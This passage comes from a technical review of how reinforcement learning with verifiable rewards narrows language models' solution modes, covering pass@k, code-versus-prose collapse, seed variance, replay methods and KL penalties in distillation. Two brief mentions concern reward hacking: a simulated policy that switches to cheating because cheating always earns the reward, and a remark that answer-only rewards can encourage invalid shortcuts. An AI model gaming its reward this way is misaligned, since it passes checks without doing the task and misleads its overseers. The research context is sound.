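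Their proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives each problem a weight based on how much an update could still add to pass@k. Eight rollouts reveal p only roughly, so the method starts by treating all values of p as equally likely and revises this after seeing m successes in n rollouts. The weight is the average of k(1 − p)^(k−1) over the revised distribution:

u(m) = k · Π (n − m + j)/(n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1

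Chen and colleagues use k = 16 in their main runs. With n = 8, problems with zero, one, two and three successes get weights of 6.0, 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19, respectively. The update excludes problems with four or more successes. The researchers combine this weighting with W-RF, an earlier method that cuts the reward for correct answers to 0.3 but keeps the full penalty for wrong ones. Each cell in the table below gives pass@1, then pass@256.

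| Method | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% | 7.4% / 53.3% |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% | 9.7% / 53.3% |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% | 9.1% / 53.3% |
| W-RF with gating | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

Gating kept the base model's pass@256 and most of the improvement in accuracy. Stopping training early, which requires no new method, recovered much of the loss on OlympiadBench and about half on Minerva. The only clear rise above the base model, on AIME 2025, is three problems out of 30. Each result comes from a single run, and the paper gives two values for W-RF's pass@256 on OlympiadBench, 73.7% and 74.6%, so differences of under a point mean little. The experiment is good evidence that a model can go through a run without losing problems it could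 already solve, but weaker evidence that it can learn to solve new ones.

### Longer and larger runs

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could take a model past its base. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest model in the 2025 comparison. They describe a discovery phase, in which training expanded what the model could solve, followed by a longer sharpening phase, in which the model improved within those new limits. Some of the early expansion could come from learning to write answers in a readable form, as on Countdown.

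*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes the opposite order, in which early training may narrow the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. The smaller runs don't fit that account well. Chen and colleagues' model gained 70 problems by epoch 2 but kept only 38 gains at epoch 20. Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run on a 1.5B model and found that pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 73%, then fell to 67%.

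The clearest gains come from a controlled experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), which used 80 unseen problems at five levels of difficulty. With 64 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved half of the easiest 16, one of the next 16, and none of the other 48. The hardest problems were practically unsolvable for it even with 1,024 attempts, but after RL the model could reliably solve them within 16 attempts. Because rewarding only the answer can encourage invalid shortcuts, the researchers also inspected the working.

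The choice of training problems also seems to matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares ordinary RLVR with a curriculum designed around the limit of what the model can solve. Ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 only a little or lowered it. The curriculum often raised it above the base model's, and the trained model solved problems that the base model had missed in 256 attempts. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' view that ordinary RLVR trains too much on problems the model already solves.

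Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a model can solve new problems, because the gain can come entirely from problems it could already solve with repeated sampling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and that its RL-trained version got right. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In the same paper, a run of 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, but that increase doesn't by itself show that the model learned to solve new problems.

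Ordinary RLVR on models of up to 32B parameters often loses more problems than it gains, though the net loss is small for some models. The newer results make it unlikely that this is a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

### Why pass@k can't show mode collapse

For a given k, pass@k depends only on p, the combined probability of all correct responses to a problem, so it doesn't show whether a model has lost solution modes. In Zhou and Li's benchmark tests, for example, SimpleRL's 7B model solved about as many problems within 64 attempts as its base model, although it began its solutions in fewer ways.

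Pass@k can also fall for reasons unrelated to the choice of method, but a narrower choice of methods can lower it too. Suppose the hard problem from the start of this section can only be solved by working backward, which succeeds in 2% of tries. A model that works backward half the time solves the problem in 1% of attempts. If training on other problems makes it work backward only 5% of the time, its success rate falls to 0.1%, and it may no longer solve the problem within k attempts.

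But the success rate would also fall to 0.1% if the model still worked backward half the time and succeeded a tenth as often when it did. The pass@k curves would be identical, so to tell these cases apart, researchers have to record which method each response uses and how often that method succeeds.

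## Code or prose: what decides which mode a run keeps

If one RLVR run drops a solution mode, a second run might keep it, and a student could then learn from both models. Lu and colleagues' case for using several teachers depends on runs differing in this way. Extra runs would add little if every run from the same starting model dropped the same modes. Which mode survives could depend on how often the starting model used each one, which one the training problems reward more, and chance.

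### A model that stopped writing code

Before RLVR, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems in prose and others by writing Python code. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained two of these models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They counted a response as code if it contained the word "python". The share of code fell steadily during training, until the models wrote almost only prose.

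At the start, prose was more accurate than code on the training problems and on three of the four test sets. Code was more accurate on the fourth, Minerva. Here are the results for the 7B model before and after training.

| Test set | Better mode at the start | Accuracy (pass@1) | Solved within a large number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | Code | 11.6% → 29.4% | 66.9% → 60.7% |
| MATH500 | Prose | 59.7% → 80.4% | 96.0% → 92.8% |
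| AIME 2024 | Prose | 16.9% → 28.0% | 81.8% → 84.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Prose | 7.0% → 14.1% | 67.6% → 58.6% |

The Minerva figures in the last column are for 256 attempts, and with that many the 1.5B model fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. Nguyen, La and colleagues attribute these losses to the disappearance of code. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B model lost even more on AIME 2025, where prose had been better from the start. The switch to prose also didn't make the model worse on single attempts at Minerva, where accuracy more than doubled. A more direct test would ask the trained model to write code for the Minerva problems it no longer solves, much as Zhou and Li supplied dropped openings on Countdown.

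The model can't have learned to avoid code one problem at a time. Training lasted 500 steps with at most 64 problems in each, or 32,000 problems in all, so the model would have met most of them no more than once. Its preference for prose must have carried over from one problem to the next. Nguyen, La and colleagues describe this carry-over with a formula. After a small update on solution y to problem x, the log-probability of solution y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

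η · A(x, y) · K

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage and K is the dot product of the two solutions' gradients. K is positive when the parameter changes that make y more likely also make y′ more likely. Two prose solutions to different problems probably have much in common in this sense, so rewarding one would promote the other at the expense of code.

### Half prose and half code

How modes are distributed across training problems can also matter, even when both modes appear equally often overall. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) tested this with supervised fine-tuning in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, which shares two authors with the previous study. They collected prose and Python solutions to GSM8K problems and built two training sets, each half prose and half code. Each problem had solutions in only one mode in the first set and in both modes in the second.

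With one mode per problem, single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems solved within many attempts rose at first and then fell sharply. That share fell only slightly with both modes for each problem. The same pattern appeared in a 7B OLMo model.

The difference comes from what each training set teaches the model to do on a single problem. Let w be the probability that the model writes code for that problem. If half the example solutions are in code, the part of the training loss that depends on the choice of mode is

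−½ ln w − ½ ln(1 − w)

which is lowest at w = ½. If all the examples for the problem are in code, the loss is −ln w, which keeps falling until w reaches 1. A model trained on one mode per problem therefore learns to commit. Nothing in the examples explains why one problem got code and another got prose, so on a new problem the model may choose by some irrelevant detail of the wording. When Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues measured how often their models wrote code for each test problem, the models trained on one mode per problem had split the problems into a mostly-code group and a mostly-prose group. The models trained on both modes stayed more balanced on individual problems.

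To see how this affects coverage, suppose only code can solve certain test problems, and it succeeds in 10% of tries.

| Model | Use of code on these problems | Accuracy | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced on every problem | 50% | 5% | 96% |
| Committed on every problem | 99% on half of them, 1% on the rest | 5% | 53% |

Both models write code half the time overall and are equally accurate, but the committed model almost never tries code on half the problems.

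Which mode a model uses also seems to depend on weak cues in models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Their training text came partly from R1, which often goes back to check its work, and partly from DeepSeek-V3, which usually works straight through. An 8B version asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7 worked straight through and answered 116. When Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues made it begin with "Okay", it checked its steps and reached the correct answer, 146. Forcing such an opening improved performance on problems of this kind by up to 60%.

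The only reinforcement learning was in a separate, artificial task, where the model had to calculate a variable at the end of one of two chains of equations. Solutions that worked forward from the known value had to pick a chain at the first step, while solutions that worked backward from the target did not. After brief supervised training, GRPO reduced coverage in models that had learned the forward solutions but not in those that had learned the backward ones. But only one chain leads to the target, so the forward models were committing to wrong guesses, not dropping a valid mode.

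Training on both modes may do less to preserve them under RLVR than under supervised training. Nguyen, La and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 answers, two of them correct. Ten rounds of supervised training on both correct answers made them equally likely, while a basic reinforcement-learning rule favoured the one that was already more likely.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, tried something similar with language models. During RLVR, they suggested four methods for each problem and sampled a separate group of rollouts for each method. The suggestions alone left the accuracy of GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B unchanged at 43.3% on AIME 2026. When they also penalized the model for letting some methods gain probability faster than others, accuracy rose to 56.7%. These figures don't measure how many modes the model kept, but they suggest that showing a model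 several methods isn't enough if training can still favour one of them.

### Head starts, accuracy and chance

In the code-and-prose experiment, the reward itself could have favoured prose, because prose was more accurate on the training problems. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a policy writes prose with probability w_p and code with probability w_c, and that their accuracies, r_p and r_c, stay fixed. Under exact gradient ascent on the logits of the two modes,

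d/dt ln(w_p / w_c) = 2 · w_p · w_c · (r_p − r_c)

The more accurate mode always gains, however rare it is at the start, and a head start affects only how fast this happens. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) prove that, with any number of modes, every mode with less than the highest average reward eventually disappears. If two modes tie for the highest reward and some other mode earns less, the one that started ahead extends its lead over the other, as in the toy policy.

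The result changes if training can also improve each mode's accuracy. Suppose a model writes code 80% of the time with 40% accuracy, and prose 20% of the time with 70% accuracy. Correct code then makes up 32% of its responses and correct prose 14%. If accuracies are fixed, the run keeps prose because it is more accurate. But if correct and incorrect responses in each mode have their own logits, as in the toy policy, the run keeps code because correct code is more common than correct prose. A language model probably falls between these two cases. To separate the effects of frequency and accuracy, researchers would need to train a model whose more common mode is less accurate.

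Which mode a run keeps also depends on how long it trains. Researchers at Geodesic, an AI alignment group, simulated a choice between doing a task properly, which worked 80% of the time, and cheating, which always earned the reward. When cheating started out rare enough, the policy first learned to do the task properly, then switched to cheating after enough further training. Similarly, a run that stops early could keep a common mode that a longer run would replace with a more accurate one.

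These influences are the same for every random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Chance affects the run because training estimates the gradient from sampled rollouts. The table below shows how often the less common of two correct modes would outnumber the other among those rollouts, assuming that the two modes together make up half of all responses and that the policy hardly changes during sampling.

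| Starting probabilities | Less common mode ahead in one group of 8 | Less common mode ahead over 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.05 | 1% | Practically never |
| 0.30 and 0.20 | 25% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.255 and 0.245 | 39% | 34% |

The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. A clear initial lead therefore soon exceeds the fluctuations, and repeated runs should keep the same mode. When two modes start nearly equal, chance can determine which one a run keeps, as in the toy policy. In Geodesic's simulations, repeated runs from an exact tie ended with very different mixtures of the two best actions, but the mixtures differed less with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

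This suggests that chance matters less for general habits than for choices specific to one problem. A preference for prose is learned from rollouts on thousands of problems, which average out most of the noise, while a choice between two valid colourings of one network may depend on only a few groups of rollouts. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' theory, training changes the probability of a solution method according to its average effect over the whole training set, so a correct but specialized method can lose probability to a more general one, even on a problem that it solves. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, one method per problem ends up with nearly all the probability, but it doesn't follow from the theorem that a second run would end up with the same method.

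Changing the starting policy can change the result. In *EASE-KV* (2026), a study of memory use in language models, a policy learned to choose among several settings. When training started from a neutral policy, the learned policy chose 0 in 85% of cases and reached 75.5% accuracy. When training started from scratch, it chose −4 in 81% of cases and reached 73.5%.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

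In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO three times, changing only the seed. They tested each model on 90 AIME problems, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3% | 43.3% | 39 |
| Seed 7 | 8.4% | 43.3% | 39 |
| Seed 42 | 7.6% | 47.8% | 43 |
| Seed 123 | 8.7% | 44.4% | 40 |

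The scores are close, but they don't show whether the runs solved the same problems. Between them, the three models could have solved as few as 43 problems or as many as all 90. For example, when Wu and colleagues compared a model before and after RLVR, each version solved 12 questions on a logic benchmark, but only 10 of those were the same. Even if two runs solved the same problems, they could have used different methods.

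Comparing lists of solved problems also requires care, because many successes are rare. Cao and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with their own version, which gives more credit to rare solutions. Twelve AIME problems were solved by only one of the two models. Across these problems, the model that solved each one produced a total of 18 correct responses in 3,072 attempts, so new samples could easily change which model solved some of them. Repeating a seed may not reproduce a score either. In a separate set of experiments, GRPO with seed 42 had a pass@128 of 37.8%, compared with 41.7% in the main experiment, although the researchers advise against comparing the two sets directly.

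Other repeated runs give some information about broad habits. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, how often programs failed by exceeding resource limits depended more on how strictly the researchers filtered the tests than on the seed. Three runs of *INFUSER* (2026), a method for training models to improve themselves, used science questions and settled on different response lengths when tested on mathematics. When the researchers added mathematics problems with checkable answers, all three settled on similar lengths. This fits the idea that chance matters more where the training data give little guidance.

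Seeds can also change one habit without changing another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three training runs all produced models that reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of responses missing the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. These studies didn't compare which valid solutions each run kept. Many repeated-run tests mainly check that a score is stable. For example, *SD-Search* (2026) reports the mean and spread of accuracy over five seeds.

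The closest direct evidence is GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, where most runs kept the answer the model already preferred. However, those runs also varied in the strength of the KL penalty, and choosing a number is much simpler than choosing how to solve a problem. Few studies appear to directly compare solution modes across seeds for mathematics and code. Geodesic lists how runs vary in language models as an open question.

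d'Aliberti and colleagues' diversity measure, PCMD, could be extended to answer it. Instead of taking two correct responses from one model, researchers would take one from each of two runs. If q_A(c) and q_B(c) are the shares of mode c in the two runs' correct responses, the chance that the responses use different modes is

1 − Σ q_A(c) · q_B(c)

Suppose each of two runs uses one of two modes in 95% of its correct responses, so that each has a PCMD of 0.095. If both mostly use the same mode, the chance that a correct response from one run differs in mode from a correct response from the other is also 0.095. If they mostly use opposite modes, it is 0.905. In the first case, a second teacher trained with a different seed would add almost nothing, and developers would have to make the runs differ in another way, such as training them on different problems. In the second case, two equally accurate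 and equally narrow teachers would together cover both modes.

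## Replaying stored solutions during training

Developers can try to keep a run from dropping modes instead of training a second teacher to cover them. Two methods from 2026 try this with replay, which stores correct solutions and keeps training the model on them. Replay acts during training, while weight interpolation repairs a finished model. Replay also works on individual solutions, while Bayesian Boundary Gating changes how much each problem counts.

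### Why a diversity bonus isn't enough

Sinha and colleagues try to preserve rare solutions by rewarding rare correct answers more, but this bonus can only apply when a group of rollouts contains such an answer. Suppose a group for the cookie problem contains six equation solutions and two wrong answers. There is no backward solution to reward, and all six equation solutions earn the same reward, so the update makes equation solutions more likely.

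d'Aliberti and colleagues prove a general version for a policy in which each mode has its own logit. If no advantage is larger than B in size, the expected size of the update to the logit of a mode with probability π is at most 2Bπ(1 − π). For a mode at 0.1%, that is about 0.002B. Replay avoids this limit because the stored solution is available whether or not the model would still write it.

A bonus can still protect modes that are common enough to appear in the samples. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), by Lochab and colleagues, aims for a policy that uses all correct answers equally often. It keeps GRPO's total advantage for the correct rollouts in a group but gives more of it to the less probable ones. If n rollouts are correct, rollout i gets the share

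w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/q_i) / Σ (1/q_j)

where q_i is its probability relative to the other correct rollouts and τ sets the strength. For two correct rollouts with q of 0.9 and 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the shares are 0.42 and 0.58, compared with 0.50 each under GRPO.

In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, UCPO's average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than GRPO's. Its average pass@1 was 2 points lower for the smallest model and about the same for the others. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' ModeBench test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, UCPO raised the diversity measure PCMD by less than 0.01 over Dr. GRPO. When all the correct rollouts in a group are identical, UCPO gives them equal shares and has no effect.

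Another bonus method, GAPO, did much better in the same test, raising PCMD by 0.225 on average. It reweights correct rollouts by how rare their mode is in the group. On PantryPlan, where the starting model's answers were already varied, GAPO kept more diversity than replay did. Neither method was tuned for ModeBench.

### Targeted Adaptive Replay

Li and colleagues, whose simulation showed that a rare mode seldom recovers, also developed Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR). Before training, they draw 128 responses to each problem from the starting model and keep the correct ones. They convert these into vectors with an embedding model and select up to three responses per problem whose vectors lie far apart. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this produced 16,930 solutions to 5,978 of the 7,500 training problems.

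During training, TAR compares each token's current probability with its probability under the starting model. Let δ be the logarithm of the starting probability minus the logarithm of the current one. A function φ turns this into a weight, equal to 1 − exp(−δ) when δ is positive and zero otherwise. A token whose probability has halved gets a weight of 0.5, and one that has fallen to a tenth gets 0.9. The loss for a stored solution is

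L = g · Σ w_t (−ln p_t) / Σ w_t

where p_t is the current probability of token t, w_t is φ(δ_t), and g is φ applied to the average δ of the whole solution.

Suppose the three tokens in a solution had probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 at the start and now have probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.95. The average δ is 0.75, so g is 0.53. Only the first token has a positive weight, so the loss is 0.53 × 3.91 = 2.06, and the update raises that token's probability. If none of the three tokens had become less likely, the loss would be zero.

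Because g is averaged over the whole solution, it can be small even when the opening has become much less likely. If the first token of a 200-token solution had the same tenfold drop in probability and nothing else changed, g would be only 0.011. If each of the other tokens had also become 2% more likely, g would be zero, although the model now starts this way a tenth as often. On Countdown, openings lost far more probability per token than the rest of the solution, so TAR could respond weakly to the loss of openings.

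Li and colleagues trained two models on the MATH problems and tested them on six math benchmarks. The GRPO baseline included a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). "GRPO with constant replay" trains on the same stored solutions without the weights. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@8.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% / 44.2% | 36.7% / 59.9% |
| GRPO | 24.8% / 45.4% | 37.9% / 60.2% |
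| GRPO with constant replay | 21.7% / 45.3% | 37.6% / 59.3% |
| TAR | 24.9% / 46.9% | 41.2% / 61.1% |

TAR's pass@8 gains over GRPO are fragile because they come mostly from AMC23, a competition set so small that each problem counts for 2.5 points. On that set, TAR solved three more problems than GRPO with the smaller model and two more with the larger one. Without AMC23, the average gains would be about 0.3 and 0.1 points.

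There is better evidence that TAR preserves solutions. Li and colleagues count a solution as forgotten if the trained model gives its full text at most a tenth of the probability that the starting model gave it. Models trained with TAR forgot 0% to 4% of the starting model's correct solutions, while models trained with GRPO forgot far more. A low rate is expected for the stored solutions, because TAR trains the model to retain them, but the rate was also low for solutions to problems outside the training set.

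Correct answers were also more varied after TAR than after GRPO. On GSM8K, the share of distinct equations in the 0.5B model's correct responses was 0.59 before training, 0.38 after GRPO and 0.54 after TAR. This measure is only a rough guide to solution modes because it can count a change of notation as a new equation.

### Re:Max and Re:Dr

d'Aliberti and colleagues collect solutions during training instead of beforehand. Their program stores the first example of each mode that ModeBench's checker identifies, up to 16 per problem. After each new group of rollouts, it also picks one problem that has stored examples and trains on all of them with the loss

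L = −(1/k) Σ ln π(e_c) / |e_c|

where k is the number of stored modes, e_c is the example of mode c, and |e_c| is its length in tokens. Adding this loss to MaxRL gives Re:Max, and adding it to Dr. GRPO gives Re:Dr.

Because each mode has only one stored example, replay uses a mode that the model found once as often as a mode it found fifty times. After narrowing, the toy policy gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02, and wrong answers 0.08. Replay changes each logit by the answer's target share minus its current probability, multiplied by a replay weight. The target share is one half for each correct answer, whereas the shares would be 50/51 and 1/51 if replay followed how often the model found each one.

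| Response | Current probability | Push with equal practice | Push with practice by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode found fifty times | 0.90 | −0.40 | +0.08 |
| Mode found once | 0.02 | +0.48 | −0.0004 |
| Wrong answers | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

One replay step of size 0.5 would raise the rare mode's probability from 2.0% to 3.0% if both modes are replayed equally, but lower it to 1.9% if they are replayed in proportion to their frequency. Equal replay would also raise the probability of a wrong answer from 8.0% to 9.2%, because it takes so much probability from the common mode. The reward update works against this increase in wrong answers.

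As the rare mode's probability approaches zero, the push it receives approaches one half rather than zero. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that no stored mode's probability can fall to zero if the set of stored modes stays fixed, each mode has its own logit, and training uses exact average updates. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaying stored modes equally rather than by frequency produced 0.32 more distinct correct answers per problem in eight responses, while pass@8 was about the same.

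On ModeBench Level 1, this model's pass@8 was 90% higher with Re:Max than with Dr. GRPO, and it had 1.9 times as many effective modes. Ordinary training had left about one effective mode, so Re:Max still left only about two. Part of the gain comes from switching from Dr. GRPO to MaxRL, so the next table isolates the effect of replay by comparing each method with the same algorithm without replay. Results are averaged over tasks and, in nearly every case, five seeds.

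| Model | Re:Dr over Dr. GRPO: pass@8 | PCMD | Re:Max over MaxRL: pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 points | +0.29 | +30.7 points | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 points | +0.27 | +13.3 points | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 points | +0.13 | +15.4 points | +0.09 |

More computation doesn't explain these gains. Giving Dr. GRPO 50% more rollouts, through longer training or larger groups, slightly lowered its pass@8. Replay added only about 1% to the total running time.

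But much of the benefit doesn't depend on storing several modes. When Re:Dr kept only the first mode found for each problem, average pass@8 rose from 0.44 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 for the full method. PCMD rose from 0.004 to 0.22, compared with 0.37. Keeping one mode therefore achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain in pass@8 and more than half of its gain in diversity.

### Why the gains differ so much

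Replay had more room to help on ModeBench than in Li and colleagues' experiments. Under Dr. GRPO, 1.5% to 36% of the 0.5B model's groups contained both right and wrong answers, depending on the task. The other groups gave no reward signal, so the model learned only from replay on those updates. By contrast, Li and colleagues' GRPO baseline was still learning, and its pass@8 was slightly above the starting model's.

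A single MathIR run with Qwen2.5-7B is an extreme case. Pass@8 fell from 0.23 to zero under MaxRL but rose to 0.74 under Re:Max. Re:Max's PCMD was only 0.02, however, so replay raised the model's accuracy without giving it a second way to solve the problems.

Replay also has less room to help on the mathematics benchmarks. Their answer keys don't distinguish between correct derivations, so a new derivation raises pass@8 only if it solves a problem the model otherwise misses. When d'Aliberti and colleagues applied their method to six such benchmarks, it could store only one solution per problem. Re:Dr's pass@32 was 0.6 to 8.3 points above Dr. GRPO's, and Re:Max differed from MaxRL by at most 3.3 points in either direction on the four benchmarks they compared. The same method gained much less on ordinary mathematics, which suggests that the choice of test explains much of the difference between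 TAR's results and Re:Max's.

### Replay compared with a KL penalty

A KL penalty doesn't require stored solutions. In the narrowed toy policy, a penalty with β = 0.05 was too weak to offset the reward. With β = 0.3, the penalty would narrow the gap between the correct answers at a rate of 0.10, faster than the 0.07 at which the reward widens it. But a strong penalty also makes it harder for the model to unlearn its original mistakes.

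d'Aliberti and colleagues added penalties with six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3, to Dr. GRPO. Here are the results for the strongest penalty on two tasks.

| Task | Method | PCMD | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| PantryPlan | Re:Dr | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| MathIR | Re:Dr | 0.04 | 0.82 |

The penalty did better than replay on PantryPlan, where the starting model was already varied and fairly accurate. On MathIR, the penalty kept slightly more variety but prevented most of the learning. On graph colouring, no tested penalty matched replay's combination of accuracy and diversity. A penalty is a reasonable choice when the starting model already has the modes that developers want to keep, and replay is better when the model has to discover them.

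Reversing the KL divergence makes the penalty behave more like replay. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the current policy's responses, so a mode that has nearly vanished hardly affects it. The forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the starting model's responses. If a mode's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.02, its term in the usual penalty is 0.02 × ln(0.1) = −0.05. Its term in the forward version is 0.20 × ln(10) = 0.46 and keeps growing as the mode disappears.

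*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called DPH-RL. The method sets aside the problems that the starting model solves in nearly all of eight attempts and stores its correct answers. The model then trains on these answers using either the forward divergence or the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, and trains on the other problems without a divergence penalty. The only part of the forward divergence that training can change is the average of −ln π(y) over the stored answers, which is a replay loss.

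They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries and tested it on two sets, BIRD, which matched the training data, and Spider, which did not.

| Method | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Usual KL penalty | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% |

On BIRD, the direction of the divergence made almost no difference. On Spider, the forward version recovered about 5 of the 13 points that GRPO had lost. The method was less successful in Li and colleagues' comparison with TAR, where its pass@8 was slightly below GRPO's at 0.5B and 2 points below at 1.5B.

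DPH-RL changes both the divergence and the data, so these results can't separate their effects. *DyJR* (2026) keeps the stored solutions fixed and varies only the divergence, using Qwen3-4B. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 29.4% with the usual KL direction, 32.5% with forward KL and 34.1% with Jensen–Shannon, compared with 29.8% for GRPO. The method stores correct solutions from only the last eight training steps, and extending this to 64 steps lowered accuracy to 30.9%. Old solutions may therefore hinder learning, though these figures measure single-attempt accuracy, not how many modes the model kept.

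### Modes that replay can't keep

Replay can preserve only solutions the model has already found. Both TAR and Re:Max draw 128 rollouts per problem to collect solutions. A mode with a steady probability of 1% would appear in 72% of such sets, but one at 0.1% would appear in only 12%. Re:Max spreads its draws over eight passes through the training problems, so a mode that becomes rarer during training has to appear early to be stored. In Re:Dr's runs with the 0.5B model, the average number of stored modes per problem ranged from 1.15 to 6.88 across the five tasks, well below the limit of 16.

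TAR also stores nothing for problems that the starting model never solved in its 128 attempts, which were about 20% of the training problems at 0.5B and 13% at 1.5B. It chooses solutions by the distance between their embeddings, which may not reflect differences in method. Re:Max avoids this mismatch only where a checker can identify the mode.

The models are also small. Li and colleagues tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated their ModeBench runs only on models of up to 3 billion. The latter group also ran a 7B model on four tasks, with one seed each. Replay raised pass@8 substantially on three of them, but on PantryPlan it added only 2 points and PCMD fell slightly. Neither group trained a student on its models, so neither tested whether a teacher that keeps more modes through replay passes them on.

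## One RL-trained teacher and one student

In arguing for several teachers, Lu and colleagues assume that a student will also lack the solution methods its teacher lost. Testing this assumption requires separating three kinds of reliability. A teacher's answers can be correct, its correct answers can cover the valid ways of solving a problem, and its token scores can improve text that the student wrote. A model may do well on one and badly on another. For example, SimpleRL usually solved the cookie problem but never worked backward. The teachers that Ma, Liu and colleagues tested solved whole problems well but could be much less accurate when continuing a student's partial solution.

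### Forward and reverse KL

Distillation usually minimizes a KL divergence between the teacher's distribution T and the student's distribution S. It can run in either direction:

forward KL: KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(z) ln[T(z) / S(z)]

reverse KL: KL(S ‖ T) = Σ S(z) ln[S(z) / T(z)]

Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, and a student reduces it by learning to predict the teacher's text. Reverse KL, the usual objective in on-policy distillation, averages over the student's choices. The common token score is ln T − ln S, where T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and student give the token. This score estimates negative reverse KL from a single sample, as Jin, Min and colleagues explain in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026).

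Suppose the teacher uses three modes in shares of 0.90, 0.10 and 0, while the student starts with 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume a single token decides the mode. The table shows both divergences for the starting student and four versions it might become.

| Student's shares | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 (start) | 0.62 | infinite |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 (same as teacher) | 0 | 0 |
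| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.999, 0.001, 0 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.81, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.11 | infinite |

Both divergences are zero only when the student matches the teacher, so a student that can match it ends with the second mode at 0.10 under either one. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) makes the general point that the direction of the divergence matters only when student and teacher differ substantially, for example because the student is too small to match the teacher.

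Suppose the student could learn only one of two pairs of probabilities, 0.60 and 0.40 or 0.999 and 0.001. Forward KL would favour the first pair, and reverse KL would favour the second, in which one mode is almost lost. Like the KL penalty in training, reverse KL gives little weight to a mode that the student rarely produces.

Reverse KL is also slow to bring back a rare mode. Gradient descent moves a mode's logit at the rate T − S on forward KL and S · [ln(T/S) + KL(S ‖ T)] on reverse KL. The reverse KL rate shrinks along with the mode, much as the reward's push does in the toy policy. When the student gives the second mode a probability of 0.001, the rates are 0.099 for forward KL and 0.005 for reverse KL. Scoring only sampled tokens has the same weakness. Song and Zheng explain that a negative score raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities under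 the student, so a token that is likely under the teacher but very unlikely under the student gains very little.

Neither direction can teach the third mode, because the teacher never uses it. Both also remove it from a student that already has it, but reverse KL does so more strongly. Under forward KL, the third mode contributes nothing to the sum, and the student loses it only because matching the teacher's 0.90 and 0.10 leaves no probability for anything else. Keeping 10% there raises the divergence by only 0.11. Under reverse KL, any probability there makes the divergence infinite. A real teacher would give the mode some tiny probability, but even if that were 1 in 10,000, the reverse KL in the last row would be about 0.60.

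*Compatibility Matters* (2026) proves that a student keeps some probability on every successful mode, assuming the teacher divides its successful responses equally among the modes. The guarantee is stronger when the teacher is better aligned with the student. It doesn't cover a teacher narrowed by RLVR, because such a teacher produces some successful modes more often than others.

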